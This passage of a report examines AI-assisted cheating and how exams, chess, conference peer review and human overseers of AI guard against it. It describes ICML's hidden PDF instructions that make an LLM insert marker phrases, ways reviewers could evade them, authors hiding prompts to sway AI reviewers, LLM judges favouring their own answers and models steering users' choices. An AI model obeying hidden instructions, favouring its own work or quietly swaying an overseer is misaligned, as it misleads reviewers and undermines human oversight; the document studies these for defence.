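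The harm done by checking a candidate's glasses depends on when the check happens. Handing them over at the door for ten seconds does very little harm, but a candidate who has them taken away in the middle of a maths paper can't read the questions and may not recover his concentration. So most of the checking should happen before the exam starts, with a spare pair or a quick second opinion available for anyone whose frames look odd. Proctors would still have to watch for swapped glasses after a toilet break.

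Hearing aids are more difficult because many can receive sound wirelessly, as an illicit earpiece does, and a scanner that looks for electronics will react to both. Taking them away is not a solution, especially in a listening test. An exam board can ask candidates to register their aids in advance, have someone who knows the model check its settings, and seat the wearer near a proctor. This takes some planning, so a government that sets its rules in the week of the exam is likely to treat these candidates badly.

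The law also limits what proctors may do. In South Korea they cannot search a candidate's belongings without consent, and officials thought thermal cameras were highly unlikely to be used because of privacy concerns, according to ABC News' *AI cheating fears spook South Korea ahead of high-stakes college entrance exam* (2026). An exam board could make consent a condition of entry. That seems acceptable for a language test that people can retake the next month, but a teenager whose university place depends on a single day's exam has little freedom to refuse.

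Jamming, which means transmitting noise so that phones lose their connection, is illegal in South Korea. *South Korea checks every pair of glasses after AI cheating scandal* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government still considered limiting phone signals at the test sites. The ban is reasonable because the noise can spread beyond the school and stop a neighbour from calling an ambulance. Turning off the public Wi-Fi is legal and comparatively harmless, but it does little against phones with mobile data, which most people would use anyway.

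Xinhua reports that the ministry plans to pay proctors more and to deal with unfair complaints and lawsuits against them itself. This may matter more than another detector. A proctor who suspects a candidate's glasses has to interrupt him on one of the most important days of his life, and if the glasses turn out to be ordinary, she could face a complaint or a lawsuit. That risk might lead her to dismiss a light she saw in the lens.

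Other candidates may also notice cheating. President Lee Jae Myung proposed rewards of 100 million won or more for people who report it, according to the journalist Han (2026) in *Korea's college entrance exam captures global interest again*. Opponents' complaints worked well in chess, but exam candidates are supposed to look at their own papers, so they have less chance to notice cheating. A reward that large would also attract accusations from people who had seen little.

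South Korea has raised the penalties as well. At the end of October, CNA's *South Korea seeks criminal charges, 3-year exam ban for cheating* (2026) described plans for a three-year ban. By the day after the exam, the government was discussing bans of up to ten years. A longer ban deters only people who think they might get caught. Han sat within sight of proctors in two stages of one exam and cheated in another without anyone stopping him.

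In England, the government has decided to require schools to keep phones off their premises. Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, welcomed the decision in Ofqual's *Cheating in exams with high tech smart devices poses growing threat*, pointing out that invigilators have a harder job when pupils may carry a phone in the corridor but not in the exam hall. An all-day ban removes the excuse of having forgotten about the phone. It should reduce the number of phones in pockets, and probably the official number of cases, but a pupil who has bought a hidden camera to cheat will ignore it.

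### Switching off the network, or the helper

Iraq, Syria and Algeria have shut down internet access nationwide for hours at a time during national exams, mainly to stop leaked papers and answers from spreading. In India, a leak from a medical entrance exam in 2026 led to mass protests, and the education minister resigned in July.

Nearly all the harm from an internet shutdown falls on people who are not taking the exam. In a country with 30 million internet users, a three-hour shutdown on each of ten exam days takes away 900 million hours of access. If 500,000 candidates sit the exams, that is 1,800 hours of lost access per candidate. Shops cannot take card payments that depend on the connection, and hospitals and families lose ways of reaching each other.

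The benefit is much harder to measure. If fewer exam papers appear online during a shutdown, that does not show that fewer people had them, because people can't post a leaked paper while the internet is off. Someone who obtained the questions the night before can still pass them on by hand or by telephone. Comparing results between regions with and without a shutdown would give better evidence, but a national shutdown leaves no region to compare with.

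Switching off the network also doesn't stop a candidate from using a model stored on a device in the room. A phone can run a small AI model without a connection, just as it can run a chess engine. Small models make more mistakes than the best ones in a data centre, but a candidate who only wants to pass may not need the best. As small models improve, shutdowns will protect exams less while disrupting everybody else just as much.

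Chinese companies took a narrower measure during the *gaokao*, the national college entrance exam, in June 2025. Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI suspended some functions of their AI services, including photo recognition and question answering, according to Ganglani. A post on the developer site besthub.dev, *Why Exam Proctors Are Targeting Smart Glasses for Cheating Prevention*, lists the suspension hours for one of Alibaba's services as 8:00 to 11:30 and 13:00 to 18:30. It adds that DeepSeek restricted questions about high-school exams more broadly.

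Turning off photo answers during exam hours is one of the few controls that act on the helper. Losing them for nine hours a day inconveniences people who use them for ordinary purposes, but those people can still use online banking, messaging and the rest of the internet. For a national exam with fixed hours, this is clearly better than an internet shutdown.

Suspending AI services during an exam works only if nearly every company with a suitable service takes part. A candidate can get around the block with one accessible foreign service or a downloaded model. The companies also need to know when the exam takes place. Everyone in China knows the dates of the *gaokao*, but no company could suspend its service for every university midterm or licensing exam in the world. Han's laptop might have kept working during such a suspension if the AI he used ran on the laptop itself rather than on a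 company's servers.

Chinese exam authorities evidently did not rely on the suspension. The same developer post describes rules requiring candidates to remove their glasses for inspection in front of a camera, and new entrance gates in 2026 meant to detect smart glasses. Its claim of "100%" coverage presumably means that every entrance had a gate, so it gives little indication of how many smart glasses the gates would miss.

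### Why shared mistakes are better evidence than shared knowledge

Even when nobody notices a device, a candidate's answers may reveal cheating. The TOEIC organiser checks answer sheets after each test for unusual similarities. This method predates AI and was designed to find people who copy from a neighbour or buy the same list of answers.

Take a multiple-choice question that 80% of candidates answer correctly. Of the rest, 15% choose a tempting wrong option, 3% another and 2% the last. Two candidates, Anna and Ben, give the same answer. If Ben copied from Anna, or both copied from the same source, they were certain to match. If they worked independently, Ben's chance of giving Anna's answer depends on what it was:

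| Answer they share | Chance that Ben gives it honestly | Odds that the match adds in favour of a common source |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 80% | 1.25 to 1 |
| The tempting wrong one | 15% | 6.7 to 1 |
| The rarest wrong one | 2% | 50 to 1 |

Matching right answers are little evidence of copying, because anyone who knows the subject will give them. On these figures, one match on the rarest wrong answer is stronger evidence than 17 matches on right answers, since 1.25¹⁷ is about 44.

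The evidence can become very strong over a whole exam. Suppose Anna and Ben each get about 90 of 100 questions right. Even if they have never met, they should share about 81 right answers, so that overlap is not evidence of cheating. On any question that Anna gets wrong, Ben has a 10% chance of being wrong too. If the three wrong options are equally popular, he has a one in 30 chance of choosing the same wrong option as Anna. Suppose Anna made ten mistakes and Ben chose the same wrong option on six of those questions. Six or more such matches would happen by chance in about one in 3.9 million pairs.

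As with chess scores, the strength of the evidence depends on how many pairs the examiner searched. A room of 30 candidates contains 435 pairs, and the chance that any of them would match this well without cheating is about 1 in 9,000. A national exam with 10,000 candidates has about 50 million pairs, and around 13 of them should match as closely as Anna and Ben even if nobody cheats. A match this close is therefore good evidence of cheating if the examiner compared two people because they sat at adjacent desks, but only a reason to investigate if a computer found it by searching the whole country.

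The popularity of each wrong option also matters. If 80% of those who get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer, Ben's chance of repeating Anna's mistake rises from one in 30 to 8%. Six shared mistakes out of ten then happen in about one in 24,000 pairs, 160 times as often as before. A fair test has to use the actual popularity of each wrong answer, preferably among candidates of similar ability, because strong candidates tend to choose different wrong answers from weak ones. Students of the same teacher may also have learned the same thing wrongly.

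With AI, candidates who have had no contact can give matching answers. Two people in different cities who photograph the same question and send it to the same model may both receive the same wrong answer, and no seating plan or phone record would connect them. Their answers won't always agree, because a model can answer the same question differently at different times, but they may agree far more often than those of two people who worked alone.

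Examiners can also give the paper to the main AI models, several times each, and compare every candidate's mistakes with the models' mistakes. For 10,000 candidates and ten models, that takes 100,000 comparisons, instead of the 50 million needed to compare every pair of candidates. At a rate of one false match in 3.9 million, examiners should expect about 0.03 false matches in the whole exam. They should collect and save the models' answers on the day of the exam, because the models may change afterwards.

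The method only works if there are mistakes to compare, however, and good models make few. Han got one question wrong out of 160. Even if the AI made that mistake too, one shared wrong answer can't prove much. He stood out because he made almost no mistakes, and a more careful cheat would add mistakes of his own, which wouldn't match anyone else's. Shared errors are more likely to expose people who use a weak model, such as a small one on a phone, than people with access to a strong one.

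Honest candidates can also pick up a model's errors. Someone who has revised with a chatbot for months may have learned a wrong rule from it, as may thousands of others, and will apply that rule in the exam without any help. Before an exam board treats a match with a model's mistakes as evidence of cheating, it has to find out how often candidates who revised with that model make the same mistakes unaided.

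## Reviewers and raters who secretly used AI

People who judge other people's work have less to gain from any particular verdict than an exam candidate has from a good grade, but many of them have also used AI models against the rules. The best documented case comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major venue for AI research. In March 2026 its organisers announced that they had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers associated with those papers had used a large language model (LLM) after agreeing not to.

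A conference reviewer has much in common with a human overseer of AI. The reviewer reads a submitted paper, writes an assessment and gives a score. A more senior researcher, called an area chair, then weighs several reviews against each other. This works best if each reviewer forms an opinion independently.

### Two sets of rules

Before choosing its rules, ICML surveyed people who had reviewed for it the year before. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of respondents to the second survey strongly preferred a ban on LLMs, while about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed to use them. Only 74 of the 500 people asked replied, but the organisers adopted both policies because respondents were so divided.

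Policy A banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing. Policy B let reviewers ask an LLM about background concepts and related work, and use it to polish a review they had written. According to ICML, they could not ask it to summarise the paper, identify strengths and weaknesses, or suggest questions for the authors.

The organisers put reviewers under Policy A, the ban, only if they had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine, so those who broke it had little excuse. The second survey had also asked reviewers who preferred Policy B whether they would comply with a ban. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that non-compliance would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", and warned that people may overstate their honesty in surveys.

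### How the hidden marks worked

ICML's organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, telling any LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. A person reading the page would not see the instruction, but an LLM given the file would usually read it. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain that they drew the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000, which allows about 14.4 billion different pairs.

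The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Its main advantage is that the organisers don't need to know how honest reviewers write. Regan's chess test depends on a model of honest play, and an ordinary AI-text detector depends on samples of human writing, which can go out of date as people's style changes. Here the organisers draw the mark at random, so if an honest review happens to contain *k* of the *N* possible marks, the chance that one of them is the mark drawn for that paper is *k*/*N*, whatever the reviewer's style.

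If an honest review contains ten phrases from ICML's dictionary, those phrases make 45 pairs, so the chance that the review contains the paper's own pair is 45 in 14.4 billion, or about 1 in 320 million. Across 40,000 such reviews, the chance of any false match is about 1 in 8,000. For the real reviews, the organisers calculated a similar probability, 0.0001, of wrongly flagging even one under Policy A.

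A conference that checks many reviews needs a large number of possible marks to keep false accusations rare. In one version of the method, the mark is an invented citation at the start of the review, drawn from 109,989 possibilities. If the organisers check 10,000 reviews and accept a 1% chance of any false accusation, the usual correction for multiple testing limits the risk for each review to one in a million. The probability of a chance match is about one in 110,000, so the organisers could never flag anyone under this correction.

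Rao and colleagues instead count how often any of the possible marks appears across all the reviews. If honest reviewers open with one of these citations 100 times in total, the chance of any false match is at most 100/109,989, or about 0.09%, so the organisers can act on every match.

### What ICML found and what it did

The marks exposed 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. A person then checked each one to make sure the reviewer had not simply noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it. The organisers deleted all 795. Fifty-one reviewers had the marks in more than half of their reviews, so the organisers deleted the rest of their reviews too and removed them from the reviewer pool.

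The heaviest penalty was the rejection of the reviewers' own papers. ICML requires one author of each submission to be nominated as a reviewer, known as a reciprocal reviewer. Of the 506 people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers for which they had been nominated. The other 108 lost no papers this way because they were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

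Agarwal and colleagues said they were judging only whether the reviewer had used an LLM, not the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions. Some reviewers later wrote to them to accept responsibility.

### Why the marks miss a borrowed opinion

Organisers can detect the mark only if the reviewer gives the model the PDF, the model follows the hidden instruction, and the reviewer leaves the phrases in. In ICML's tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues found that over 94% of marked reviews kept their mark after another LLM had paraphrased them, so using a second model to disguise a review is unlikely to remove the mark.

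A more careful reviewer could ask the model for the paper's three worst weaknesses, close the window and write them up from memory. The odd phrases would disappear because they had nothing to do with the argument. The method had been public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and the organisers admitted that it "may only catch some of the most egregious and careless uses".

The mark also only fits in a long enough text. Identifying one pair among 14.4 billion takes about 34 bits, which fit easily in a few paragraphs but are far more than a score on a seven-point scale can hold. A reviewer who asked a model only for a score could therefore copy it exactly without copying any mark. This is a serious limitation for AI oversight, where many verdicts are even shorter.

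An anonymous survey after the reviewing suggests how much the marks missed. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of respondents under Policy A admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% under Policy B admitted at least one use that the policy explicitly forbade. Allowing some uses evidently did not prevent forbidden ones, perhaps because a reviewer who already has the paper open in a chatbot can get an assessment of it by asking one more question.

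If half of ICML's 17,000 reviewers worked under Policy A, a rate of 22.5% would mean about 1,900 rule-breakers, nearly four times as many as the marks exposed. This estimate is rough because only 1,486 people answered the survey, and those who had broken the rules may have been less willing to reply. Some of the admitted uses may also have been minor, such as asking what a term meant.

### No change in the average score

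ICML randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to the two policies, so Dudík could measure the policies' effects. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer, but the policy made almost no difference to scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the experiment compared two rules and people broke both. If 22.5% of one group and 70% of the other used an LLM, the difference between the groups would be less than half the effect of using one.

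The mean score across papers is also a poor measure of whether reviewers are independent. If four reviewers each misjudge a paper by about one point, in unrelated directions, some of their errors cancel and their average is typically off by half a point. If all four secretly pass on the opinion of one equally accurate model, no errors cancel and their average is off by about a full point. Over thousands of papers, the mean score could be the same in both cases, although in the second the area chair would be getting one opinion instead of four.

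### Objections to the trap

Some researchers objected to hidden marks in principle. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another large AI conference, used a similar method in 2026. The computer scientist Sören Auer complained that it amounted to "treating your reviewers as suspects", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

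Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which can make the hidden text visible. When he found an instruction in a NeurIPS paper, he assumed its authors had planted it to influence reviewers and initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding another instruction in a second paper and reading about them online. Other reviewers may not have found out in time, so a trap for reviewers could have harmed innocent authors.

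Another reviewer, Sara Atito, said she had found the same instruction in all four of her NeurIPS papers. If the phrases were identical, NeurIPS lost the method's main advantage, which depends on a separate random draw for each paper. One of the reported phrases was "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. NeurIPS would not discuss the details, saying that this would make the marks less effective.

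The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht called ICML's operation a sting in a post that Theory of Computing Report republished as *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026). He argued that ICML was punishing a symptom, because conferences of this size had already made reviewing meaningless and mechanical. He predicted that the following year people would check papers for marks before giving them to a chatbot. He is probably right, at least about people who plan ahead, though hundreds of ICML reviewers could have done the same and did not.

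Nihar Shah, who was ICML's scientific integrity chair and helped invent the method, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support". That is understandable, because authors who had spent months on a paper were tired of receiving pasted reviews. The evidence against the 506 reviewers also seems strong. The penalty is harder to defend, because papers usually have several authors and the others may not have known what their colleague was doing. But it does give co-authors a reason to choose their reviewer carefully.

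### One review in five at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had a looser rule for its 2026 meeting. Reviewers could use an LLM if they disclosed it, and ICLR held them responsible for whatever they posted. Because ICLR publishes its reviews, outsiders could test the reviews for AI use.

Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, ran its detector on ICLR reviews in November 2025. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a check, Emi ran the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It wrongly flagged about 1 in 10,000 of them as heavily AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated.

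False alarms of that kind cannot explain the result. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about eight mistakes in 76,000 reviews. Pangram has an interest in reporting a low rate, but outside tests also support one. Jessica Hullman's *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* describes an audit by the research group Epoch AI in which the detector made no mistakes on 495 human passages. Given the sample size, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, but that would produce only about 460 false alarms. The detector missed 10% of AI passages when the model had imitated a particular author, so it may also have missed some AI-written reviews.

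The boundary between "heavily AI-edited" and "fully AI-generated" is less certain. Nobody edited reviews with ChatGPT in 2022, so the old reviews can't be used to measure how often the detector confuses the two. A reviewer who wrote rough notes and asked a model to turn them into prose might be put in the wrong category. This matters because that reviewer used AI only for the words and made the judgment themselves. Hullman similarly points out that Pangram detects who put the words together and doesn't try to detect who had the ideas. A reviewer who rewrites a model's opinion by hand would therefore look entirely human.

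Emi argued that reviewers had let AI judge the papers too, because AI-written reviews gave higher scores. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), the average score was 4.4 for fully AI-generated reviews and about 4.1 for fully human ones. Chatbots tend to flatter, so this is plausible. But reviewers in a hurry may be the most likely to use AI, and they might be more lenient anyway because they have less time to find faults.

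The figures from the two conferences measure different things:

| Source | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks, ICML 2026 | About 1% of all reviews | Pasted text from reviewers under a complete ban |
| Anonymous survey, ICML 2026 | 22.5% of respondents under Policy A | Any admitted use of an LLM |
| Anonymous survey, ICML 2026 | 36.5% of respondents under Policy B | At least one admitted use that the policy forbade |
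| Pangram, ICLR 2026 | 21% of reviews | Fully AI-generated text, disclosed or not |

The ICLR figure includes any reviewers who disclosed their AI use, and the ICML marks could expose only careless reviewers, so the two figures don't show that cheating was 20 times as common at ICLR as at ICML.

ICLR ran two detectors of its own on every review. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) says it told area chairs which reviews both detectors classed as entirely AI-generated, and asked them to treat this as one sign of low quality. It did not penalise people simply for using an LLM to help with writing. This was a cautious use of the detectors, but it left much of the work to area chairs who were already busy.

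### Paid raters and survey respondents

Companies also pay large numbers of people to label data and rate answers. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier run on the summaries that 33 to 46% of the workers had used an LLM.

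That warning came when models were far weaker than they are now. Summarising is also unusually convenient to hand to a chatbot, and Veselovsky and colleagues cautioned that the rate could differ for other work. A rater who only picks the better of two answers produces no text to classify, and if they read a model's choice on a second screen, their keystrokes may look normal.

In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood describes an AI agent he built that could fill in a whole survey without a person. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks it faced, which are simple questions that researchers include to weed out bots and careless respondents. Seeded items for overseers are similar, and anyone who copies a good model's answers will pass them.

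Westwood showed what such a program can do but did not measure how many respondents use one. Neither his experiment nor the 2023 study gives a rate of AI use among the people now paid to compare chatbots' answers. The ICML survey is more recent and included direct questions about forbidden use, but its respondents were researchers who know LLMs unusually well and do not review for a living.

### Three reasons to ask a model

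Most of the evidence is consistent with people using AI to save effort. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of 4.2 each, and Auer had eight papers to review for NeurIPS. Hullman quotes a reviewer for ICLR's 2027 meeting who openly told the authors about using AI "since I do not have enough time". Veselovsky and colleagues point out that crowd workers earn more if they work faster.

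But the hidden marks could hardly have revealed any other motive, because they expose people who paste in a model's text without reading it closely, and most of those people are in a hurry.

A conscientious reviewer might consult a model to get the review right. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews of journal articles better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. A reviewer who knows this and is unsure about a proof has a good reason to consult a model, even if the rules forbid it. None of the studies measured how many reviewers used AI for this reason.

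A reviewer who secretly uses AI to get the right answer could do more harm to an oversight system than a lazy one. Lazy reviewers write long, bland reports that area chairs can learn to recognise. Someone who wants to be right will ask the AI about the hardest cases, where help is most useful, just as a chess player gains most from a hint in a critical position. They will then check that the answer sounds sensible and put it in their own words. The organisation loses the reviewer's independent opinion in the cases where it needed one.

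NeurIPS has planned an experiment that could reveal more about what reviewers ask LLMs for. Reviewers who consent will use an LLM while the conference logs every prompt and response. They will know about the logging, so they may not ask what they would ask in private.

The third possibility is that someone else influences the verdict. The Transmitter reports that researchers have hidden messages in their own papers to make AI tools review them favourably. A reviewer who secretly gives such a paper to a chatbot may unknowingly pass on a verdict that the author wrote. In ICML's tests, most models followed a hidden request to include two phrases, which indicates that the method works. They might be less likely to follow a request for a higher score.

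People can also put pressure on reviewers directly. During ICLR's discussion period, a malicious user exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors and reviewers. The organisers immediately received reports of threats, harassment and attempts at collusion, which left reviewers feeling pressured to change their scores. ICLR restored all scores to what they had been before the authors' replies, when the flaw first appeared, and assigned new area chairs. None of this required AI, but it shows that authors will try to influence reviewers whose names they know.

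### Has a model coached an overseer on its own initiative?

In every case above, a person first gave the model a paper or a task, and no model began coaching an overseer on its own initiative. However, these studies were not designed to look for unprompted coaching, and the marks and detectors would not distinguish it from help that the reviewer had requested.

The closest large study concerns ordinary users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that risked distorting people's beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. The Decoder reports that the problem arose because users asked Claude what to do and usually accepted the answer without objection, not because Claude pushed them in a particular direction.

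A model can still influence a person who asked only for help. Hullman describes a recent Anthropic experiment that gave models a preference for certain recommendations and then had people use the models for a task. Most of the time, people adopted the model's preference, and many thought the recommendation had been their own idea. An overseer in that position could honestly say in an anonymous survey that no model had influenced the verdict.

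## Which controls would work for people who oversee AI

A chess federation can ban all outside help because it wants to know how well the player plays. An organisation that oversees AI wants to find the system's mistakes, so it should usually allow a tool that helps people find more of them. This makes its rules harder to write. ICML's list of permitted and forbidden uses did not stop the forbidden ones. An overseer needs a simpler rule, such as "record your own verdict first, then use any approved tool".

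Other differences make the rule harder to enforce. Many overseers work remotely and may have a phone within reach. They have no equivalent of a chess rating, so nobody knows how many mistakes to expect from them. Some decisions can't wait, such as when an agent is about to delete a database. A verdict of "approve" or "reject" is also too short to hold a hidden mark like the ones ICML put in its papers.

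### Advisers that prefer their own work

The adviser may also be related to the system under review. A chess engine has no ties to either player, but an overseer may secretly ask a model whether a report that the same model wrote is good enough. If the model is biased toward its own work, the answer will be "yes" too often.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured this preference in medical question answering by comparing the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank outside models gave it. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside models did, even if its answers rarely came first. Models also favoured answers from their own family by about the same amount. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the author's name is not much of a safeguard. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a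 similar pattern among models that judge text about images. Within the Qwen family, the judge favoured the other model in nine of the 12 pairings.

Some of this self-preference may be incompetence. A model that can't solve a maths problem is likely to approve its own wrong answer, but it might approve another model's wrong answer just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by using answers from models of similar ability as a baseline. On one set of maths problems, the average self-preference shrank by almost 99%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of the 11 models still had a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

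The mistake goes undetected either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Consulting a model from a different developer should remove most of the favouritism, but it will not help with a problem that is too hard for all current models.

### When the case file does the persuading

An overseer with no phone and no secret adviser still has to read the AI system's output, which often includes an explanation of why it is right. Reading that material can be enough to persuade the overseer. The bidding tray in bridge posed a similar problem, because players could misuse it but it had to stay on the table.

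Researchers have studied automation bias for decades, mostly with simpler machines. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes several experiments. Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files, some with an algorithm's risk score. Participants anchored on the score, and in some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Skitka and colleagues found in 1999 that people doing aviation tasks cross-checked less when they had an automated aid.

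Chatbots probably make this worse in one respect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that their advice comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible, and that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. So an agent's explanation should point to a line in a log that the overseer can open in a few seconds, because a well-written paragraph about why the command is safe may do more harm than good.

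The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An employer has some control over all three.

### Nine controls from games and exams

Four of the nine controls in the table would transfer to oversight as they are, four would need changes, and delay would not suit it at all:

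| Control | Assessment | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Device-free rooms | Transferable with changes | Practical only for a few important decisions made on site |
| Managed computers | Transferable | A phone next to the screen |
| Separated reviewers | Transferable with changes | Both may consult the same model |
| Verdict recorded before any AI opinion is shown | Transferable | Someone may have asked a model already |
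| Random assignment | Transferable | Needs several reviewers with similar skills |
| Delay | Unsuitable | The helper may already have the case |
| Access logs | Transferable with changes | Cover only the organisation's own systems |
| Confidential reporting | Transferable | A person working alone has no witnesses |
| Statistical triggers | Transferable with changes | No rating to compare with |

### Rooms and computers

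Jurors, like people who oversee AI, have to reach their decisions without outside help. In England and Wales, the *Juries Act 1974* (1974) lets a judge order jurors to hand in their phones and other communications devices. The judge must consider the order necessary or expedient in the interests of justice and its terms proportionate. The order can apply only while the jurors are in the court building or otherwise in the court's care. According to the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015), a security officer may search a juror for a device covered by the order, but must ask for it before seizing it.

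A device-free room for overseers could work in the same way. The employer would announce the rule in advance and apply it only to a few decisions, such as whether to release a new model, and only while they were being made. Governments already keep personal phones out of rooms where officials read classified papers, though mainly to prevent leaks. But thousands of raters work from home, and searching their homes would be unacceptably intrusive. It also wouldn't work, since the phone could be in the next room.

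An oversight room should exclude any device that can run a program, apart from the computer provided for the work. A parallel rule for inquest juries, *Surrender of electronic communications devices by jurors* (2017), is narrower. It covers anything designed or adapted to send or receive signals over a network, which includes a phone in flight mode but arguably not an offline gadget that runs a small model.

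The employer should manage that computer so it can decide which AI tools run on it, block the others, and make sure that the system under review can't send the overseer anything outside the case file. Overseers could still consult an AI on their phones, but copying the material would be less convenient. They would have to photograph every page of a 50-page transcript to get advice on it, though they could ask about a one-line command by typing a few words.

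### Choosing and separating the reviewers

Under random assignment, software picks the reviewer just before a case opens. This prevents anyone with an interest in the outcome from pressuring the reviewer in advance, as people tried to do after reviewers' names leaked at ICLR. It also prevents reviewers from choosing the easy cases.

It also partly substitutes for a rating, because over time everyone gets a similar mix of cases. Suppose reviewers refuse 6% of requests on average and each has handled 500. The expected number of refusals is 30, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 5.3. A reviewer with 12 refusals is about 3.4 standard deviations below average, which is unlikely to be chance. The cause could still be fatigue, carelessness or an unusually relaxed view of risk, so a manager should look at the cases before suspecting coaching.

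Keeping two reviewers apart stops them from copying each other, much as the screen in bridge was meant to stop partners from signalling. But two people in separate rooms can still ask the same model. An employer who wants two independent opinions should therefore give the reviewers tools from different developers, or have one of them work without AI.

### Verdict first, advice second

*Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. In practice, the software would lock the overseer's first verdict, then show the AI's recommendation and allow a revision. The organisation would keep both verdicts.

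This seems the best of the nine controls for everyday work. It takes a few seconds, works at home, and shows how much the AI's advice helps. For example, an overseer might get 30 of 200 cases wrong at first. After seeing the AI's opinion, she corrects 18 of those mistakes but changes six right verdicts to wrong ones, for a net gain of 12. If those six were the most dangerous cases, the employer would want to know that before concluding that the advice helped.

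This method can't prevent someone from asking a model before giving the first verdict. People should be less tempted to ask if they will be allowed help a moment later, but some still will. The method also does little to protect overseers from persuasive material in the case file. When an overseer reviews an agent's command, the software could first show the command and its likely effects, then show the agent's explanation only after the overseer has answered.

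Of these controls, delay would work least well for AI oversight. Delaying a broadcast keeps outside helpers from following a game live, but a helper that produced the output under review already has it, much as a poker insider can already see the hole cards. Making the overseer wait before answering would only give them more time to ask for help.

Holding back an irreversible action until a second person has looked at it is a much better use of time. It is compatible with acting urgently if any one overseer may stop the system immediately but two must approve a dangerous step.

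### Logs and reports

Secret AI use by jurors is hard for American courts to reconstruct. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) notes that a court would have to determine which chatbot a juror used, what the juror asked, what the chatbot answered and how the answer affected the deliberations. At the time, nobody had reported a civil verdict being overturned because a juror used AI, but according to the article, such misconduct has probably gone undetected.

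A phone company's records would not help much, because even a complete list of calls and texts would not show a question typed into a chatbot app. In September 2026 a defence lawyer in Massachusetts, where jurors may not use phones during deliberations, asked a judge for a record of one juror's calls and texts, according to *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror* (Casey, 2026). The lawyer's claim about phone use was only an allegation.

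An employer is better placed than a court because it can log every query to the approved tool, along with the case on the screen. If an overseer's verdict later proves wrong, an investigator can see what advice the overseer had. The agent under review should not have access to these logs, since it may have permission to change files elsewhere on the network.

Other help will be discovered mainly if somebody reports it. The Ninth Circuit's *1.15 Conduct of the Jury*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, bans research of any kind and requires jurors exposed to outside information to notify the court in a signed note. It doesn't mention AI chatbots by name. National Law Review recommends that lawyers ask for instructions that do. This is sensible because many people may not think of asking a chatbot a question as research.

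Jurors in England and Wales must keep their discussions secret, but the law makes exceptions for misconduct. According to the CPS, the public prosecution service, jurors can report misconduct to the judge, who can pass the report to the police, and the jurors may then tell the police what happened. Overseers' confidentiality agreements need a similar exception. Overseers should report misconduct to someone outside the team, given how the French chess federation first handled its captain in 2010. Those who promptly report their own lapses should usually keep their jobs, because the organisation can then repeat the review before any harm is done.

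### Twenty items that models get wrong

A seeded item is a test case with a known answer, mixed unannounced into real work. The dangerous commands planted in the Claude Code study were seeded items. They revealed inattention very well but would not reveal coaching, because a good model would have caught most of them. Detecting coaching requires items that leading models get wrong and a careful person usually gets right.

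The following example is illustrative, and its error rates are invented. Over several months an overseer receives 20 such items. Someone who works independently gets 15% of them wrong, or three on average. Someone who takes every verdict from a model gets 60% wrong, or 12 on average, since models don't all fail on the same items every time. The organisation flags anyone with at least eight errors. If each item carries the same chance of error *p*, the probability of exactly *k* errors is

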